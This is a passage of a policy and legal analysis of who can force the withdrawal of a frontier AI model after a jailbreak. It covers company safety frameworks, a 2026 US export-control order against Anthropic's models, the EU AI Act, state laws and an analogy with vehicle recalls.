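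Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decisions, mainly through Risk Reports that the company publishes every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June, when it said other models could do what Amazon had demonstrated. But the approval rule applies to Risk Reports. A newly discovered jailbreak doesn't by itself require an extra report between the regular ones, so the policy provides the most oversight for decisions that can wait a few months.

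### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the missing numbers

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition gives the size of the harm but not the probability OpenAI would accept, so it can't serve as a limit on expected harm.

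Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets Critical Capability Levels for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. A model that reaches one can be released generally only after a company governance body judges its safety case adequate. Both frameworks rely on the company's own assessment of risk. Neither sets a misuse rate, or a number or type of safeguard bypasses, at which the company must withdraw a deployed model.

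This vagueness is normal in the industry. In their review of twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 54%. Anthropic's score applies to a version of its policy that predates version 3.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for drastic steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Stelling and colleagues allow that such discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain, but conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. This makes a withdrawal decision hard to judge, because a company can keep a jailbroken model online or take it down and argue in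 either case that it followed its framework.

The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a poor framework may still respond well in an emergency. But customers and officials can't plan around a response that nobody has described to them.

### How an export rule became a withdrawal order

In June 2026, no American statute explicitly gave officials the power to recall an AI model. They instead used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally applies these rules to goods, software and technical information.

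BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a licence, effective immediately. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these letters let BIS skip the usual process of publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments, and that BIS had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

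The order covered people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. Foreign persons include everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and organisations not incorporated in the United States.

To comply with the controls, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of each person behind each request, including people with whom it had no relationship. Checking passports when people opened accounts would not have been enough, because many requests come from a customer's software, which may pass on questions from hundreds of employees. Greenberg Traurig warned that the controls could reach internal tools, automated agents and any other system that sends prompts to the model, if foreign employees or contractors used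 it directly or indirectly. A control limited to the model's weights would have missed users, who never receive the weights, and affected only Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of those needed for the repair.

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the regulations that BIS administers, lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military-intelligence uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

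Neither provision includes a jailbreak in its test. A jailbreak can be evidence that hostile intelligence services might get something useful out of a model, but officials could have used the same powers if nobody had bypassed Fable 5. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Although the public argument in June was about a demonstrated bypass, the legal test was a level of risk, with no numerical threshold. The department could therefore lift the controls while everyone expected more jailbreaks.

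The department attached conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second ground is so broad that Anthropic can't know what would take Fable 5 offline again.

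### Whether using a model counts as an export

Because Fable 5 is a hosted model, a user abroad receives only its answers. The order was lawful only if providing those answers counts as an export.

The case against treating access to Fable 5 as a deemed export is strong. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown adds that BIS told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when the order was issued.

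Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. But a court might reply that Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt.

One argument for the government is that a foreign company can use distillation to copy some of a model's ability, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. With a lot of work, an engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still exempts that version, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

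Rozenshtein suggests a better argument: some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled. A working exploit might therefore be an export when the model sends it to someone abroad. This theory fits the government's actual concern, and it would make jailbreaks relevant because the safeguards determine whether the model gives such answers. But it would justify restricting only dangerous answers, not banning harmless uses such as helping a Canadian write a letter. To defend the full ban, the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to block dangerous answers while allowing harmless ones, and it and Anthropic disagreed about whether that was true.

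The letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify the controlled items that their answers might help someone develop. The provision on military intelligence is also a poor fit for a worldwide order, because it concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered users in Britain and Japan as well as China. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds.

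Rozenshtein called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but he wrote that on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Later analyses, which could address the letter's wording, are more sceptical, and the order looks vulnerable on the points they raise. Other powers would not have been clearly better. For example, the Treasury can restrict some cloud services under sanctions law, but that law protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

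### Appealing an export order

Anthropic had few ways to contest the order quickly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, a company directly harmed by a bureau action can appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security within 45 days, so Anthropic would have had until 27 July. The under secretary must decide within a "reasonable time" and give reasons in writing, but may refuse a hearing. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the under secretary suspends it, and the decision on the appeal is final.

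This is a weak check on an order like the one in June, because the under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, was not independent. His superior, Lutnick, had signed the letter, and Kessler defended the order before Congress in July, while the period for an appeal was still running. He might still have been willing to correct a factual mistake.

In most areas, a company can ask a federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act to overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. But Congress exempted export controls from that act's main provisions on procedure and judicial review (statute text on GovInfo). A company can still argue that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. If the government relied on classified information, it can show that information to the judge without showing it to the company.

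A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority and that the models were protected informational materials. It dropped the case once access was back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it.

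So no court decided whether using a model is an export. BIS can send the same kind of letter again, and a company that receives one will face the same uncertainty. A court may never rule on a short withdrawal, because the case becomes moot when the model returns.

### Testing before release

Ten days before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order meant to settle how the government would deal with very capable models. Under its central mechanism, described in McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had until 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier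 Model Framework* (2026), to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before release.

The threshold measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work or how often people misuse it. The order also does not let officials stop a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing and disclaims any authority to require preclearance or permits.

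In August the White House said it had discussed the testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor reported that the government was asking developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics compared the unpublished framework to approving medicines by a secret method. Semafor's columnist thought there was very little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The main benefit, in the columnist's view, was to warn the government early about new hacking abilities.

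The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers could learn which abilities the government fears most. But the government could publish its rule for using the results without revealing the questions. The rule would state what score makes a model "covered" and what happens when testers find a bypass.

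Voluntary cooperation can have much the same effect as an order. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI had just watched the Commerce Department take a competitor's models offline with a letter, so it had a strong reason to agree. A developer that complies with a request has no order to appeal, and officials don't have to identify a legal basis for the request.

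Mayer Brown suggests a more predictable use of export controls. BIS could identify the technical features that make a model a concern and publish a control on any model that has them, using its existing temporary category for new technologies. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance. Such a control would limit the release of capable models more than it would respond to jailbreaks, but it would apply to all companies equally.

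Rozenshtein goes further and argues that Congress must set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. Amodei had proposed something similar days before the June letter. Under that proposal, outside assessors would judge whether a model's risks were unacceptable, and there would be protection against political favouritism. The Remote Access Security Act would give the next export order a stronger legal basis, but it wouldn't create such a process or define how dangerous a model or a bypass has to be to justify an order.

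### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act explicitly allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. A developer that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

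Under the Act, the Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole European market or large parts of society. This test doesn't mention jailbreaks. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition of its own and is subject only to the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. The Commission would presumably still want an evaluation before taking this more drastic step.

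A reproducible universal jailbreak of a very capable model could provide the evidence for such a concern, but a narrow bypass with no capability gain almost certainly could not. Before ordering a withdrawal, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer to agree on a repair, and it can make any resulting commitments binding. A developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

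The more detailed test is in the code of practice for general-purpose models. As Stelling and colleagues note, developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. For each systemic risk, the developer has to define measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities, explain which tiers it considers acceptable, and allow for uncertainty, including the chance that its safeguards will get worse. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting or withdrawing the model.

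The code comes closer than American law to a measured threshold because it requires tiers that others can check. But the developer proposes the tiers and can base them on capabilities alone, without estimating misuse. Unless the AI Office rejects weak tiers, a company could satisfy the code by setting limits that its models will never reach.

These powers don't protect European users against decisions made elsewhere. In June, those users lost Fable 5 because of an order that no European authority had any part in. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

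### State laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law gives nobody the power to stop a release or order a withdrawal. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what would count as violating a framework. A company that has promised only to "consider" a pause can keep that promise by considering one briefly and then not pausing.

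The law may therefore discourage precise commitments. A company that promised to withdraw its model when successful misuse passed 1,000 conversations a week could be fined for breaking that promise, while a rival with a vaguer framework could not. A legislature could avoid this by requiring every framework to contain a numerical limit, even if each company chose its own.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A state could still fine a developer that concealed a serious jailbreak or broke its published promises, which might make voluntary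 withdrawal more likely.

| Who acts | What they can do | Test | Evidence needed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, under version 3.4 of its policy | Delay, pause or withdraw | A "strong argument" about catastrophic risk, with no number for misuse | Its own risk assessment, sometimes with outside review | None for users |
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence for foreign access | Technology essential to national security, or an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | None that it has to publish | To the under secretary, then limited court review |
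| US pre-release testing framework | Test models and ask for changes | A classified capability threshold | Unpublished government tests | None, because participation is voluntary |
| European Commission | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine developers that refuse | A necessary and appropriate measure, normally based on systemic risk | Documents and evaluations | EU courts |
| California's attorney general | Seek fines, but not a withdrawal | Breach of the law or of the developer's own framework | Proof of the breach in court | State courts |

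### How many failures make a defect

American courts have dealt with a similar question about cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect, and manufacturers have argued that a few failures don't prove a defect. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about pickup truck wheels that broke, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation.

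The court interpreted a "significant" number of failures as more than a trivial number. Whether a number is trivial depends on the part's failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The government does not have to explain what causes the failures. General Motors had blamed owners who overloaded their trucks, but the court counted failures caused by ordinary, foreseeable abuse as failures in normal operation.

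This approach falls between withdrawing a model after a demonstrated jailbreak and waiting for measured misuse. One broken wheel is not automatically a defect, but the government doesn't have to wait for a set number of injuries. A developer could not avoid a withdrawal by arguing that only attackers use jailbreaks, because attempts to get past the safeguards are foreseeable. It could point out, as Anthropic did in June, that comparable models fail as often. But that would be only one factor, and it would count for less when the safeguard protects against catastrophic harm.

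In a second General Motors case, in 1977, the same court found that a steering part that could break and leave the driver unable to steer posed an unreasonable risk to safety, even though few people had been hurt. By analogy, very few demonstrations of a universal jailbreak might be enough to justify withdrawing a model with Mythos-level hacking abilities, though minor jailbreaks might never be enough, however many there were.

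The analogy doesn't hold for counting failures. Wheels fail separately, so a failure rate from past years is a fair guide to the next. Someone who finds a jailbreak can reuse it and share it, and a developer can stop it from working for everyone overnight. A thousand successful uses could therefore count as a thousand failures or as one, and last month's rate may be a poor guide to next month's. A regulator would do better to estimate how many people could use a jailbreak before the developer fixes it than to count how often it has worked so far.

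The recall procedure is easier to borrow. Before ordering a recall, the agency has to share the information behind its initial finding and let the manufacturer respond. If the manufacturer still refuses, the government has to prove the defect in court. The usual remedy is a free repair, and most owners keep driving until they can get one. A process like this can take months, which would be too slow for a public jailbreak that anyone could use against a power grid. An AI law could allow an immediate temporary order in such cases if the government gave its reasons within a few days and an independent body then reviewed them.
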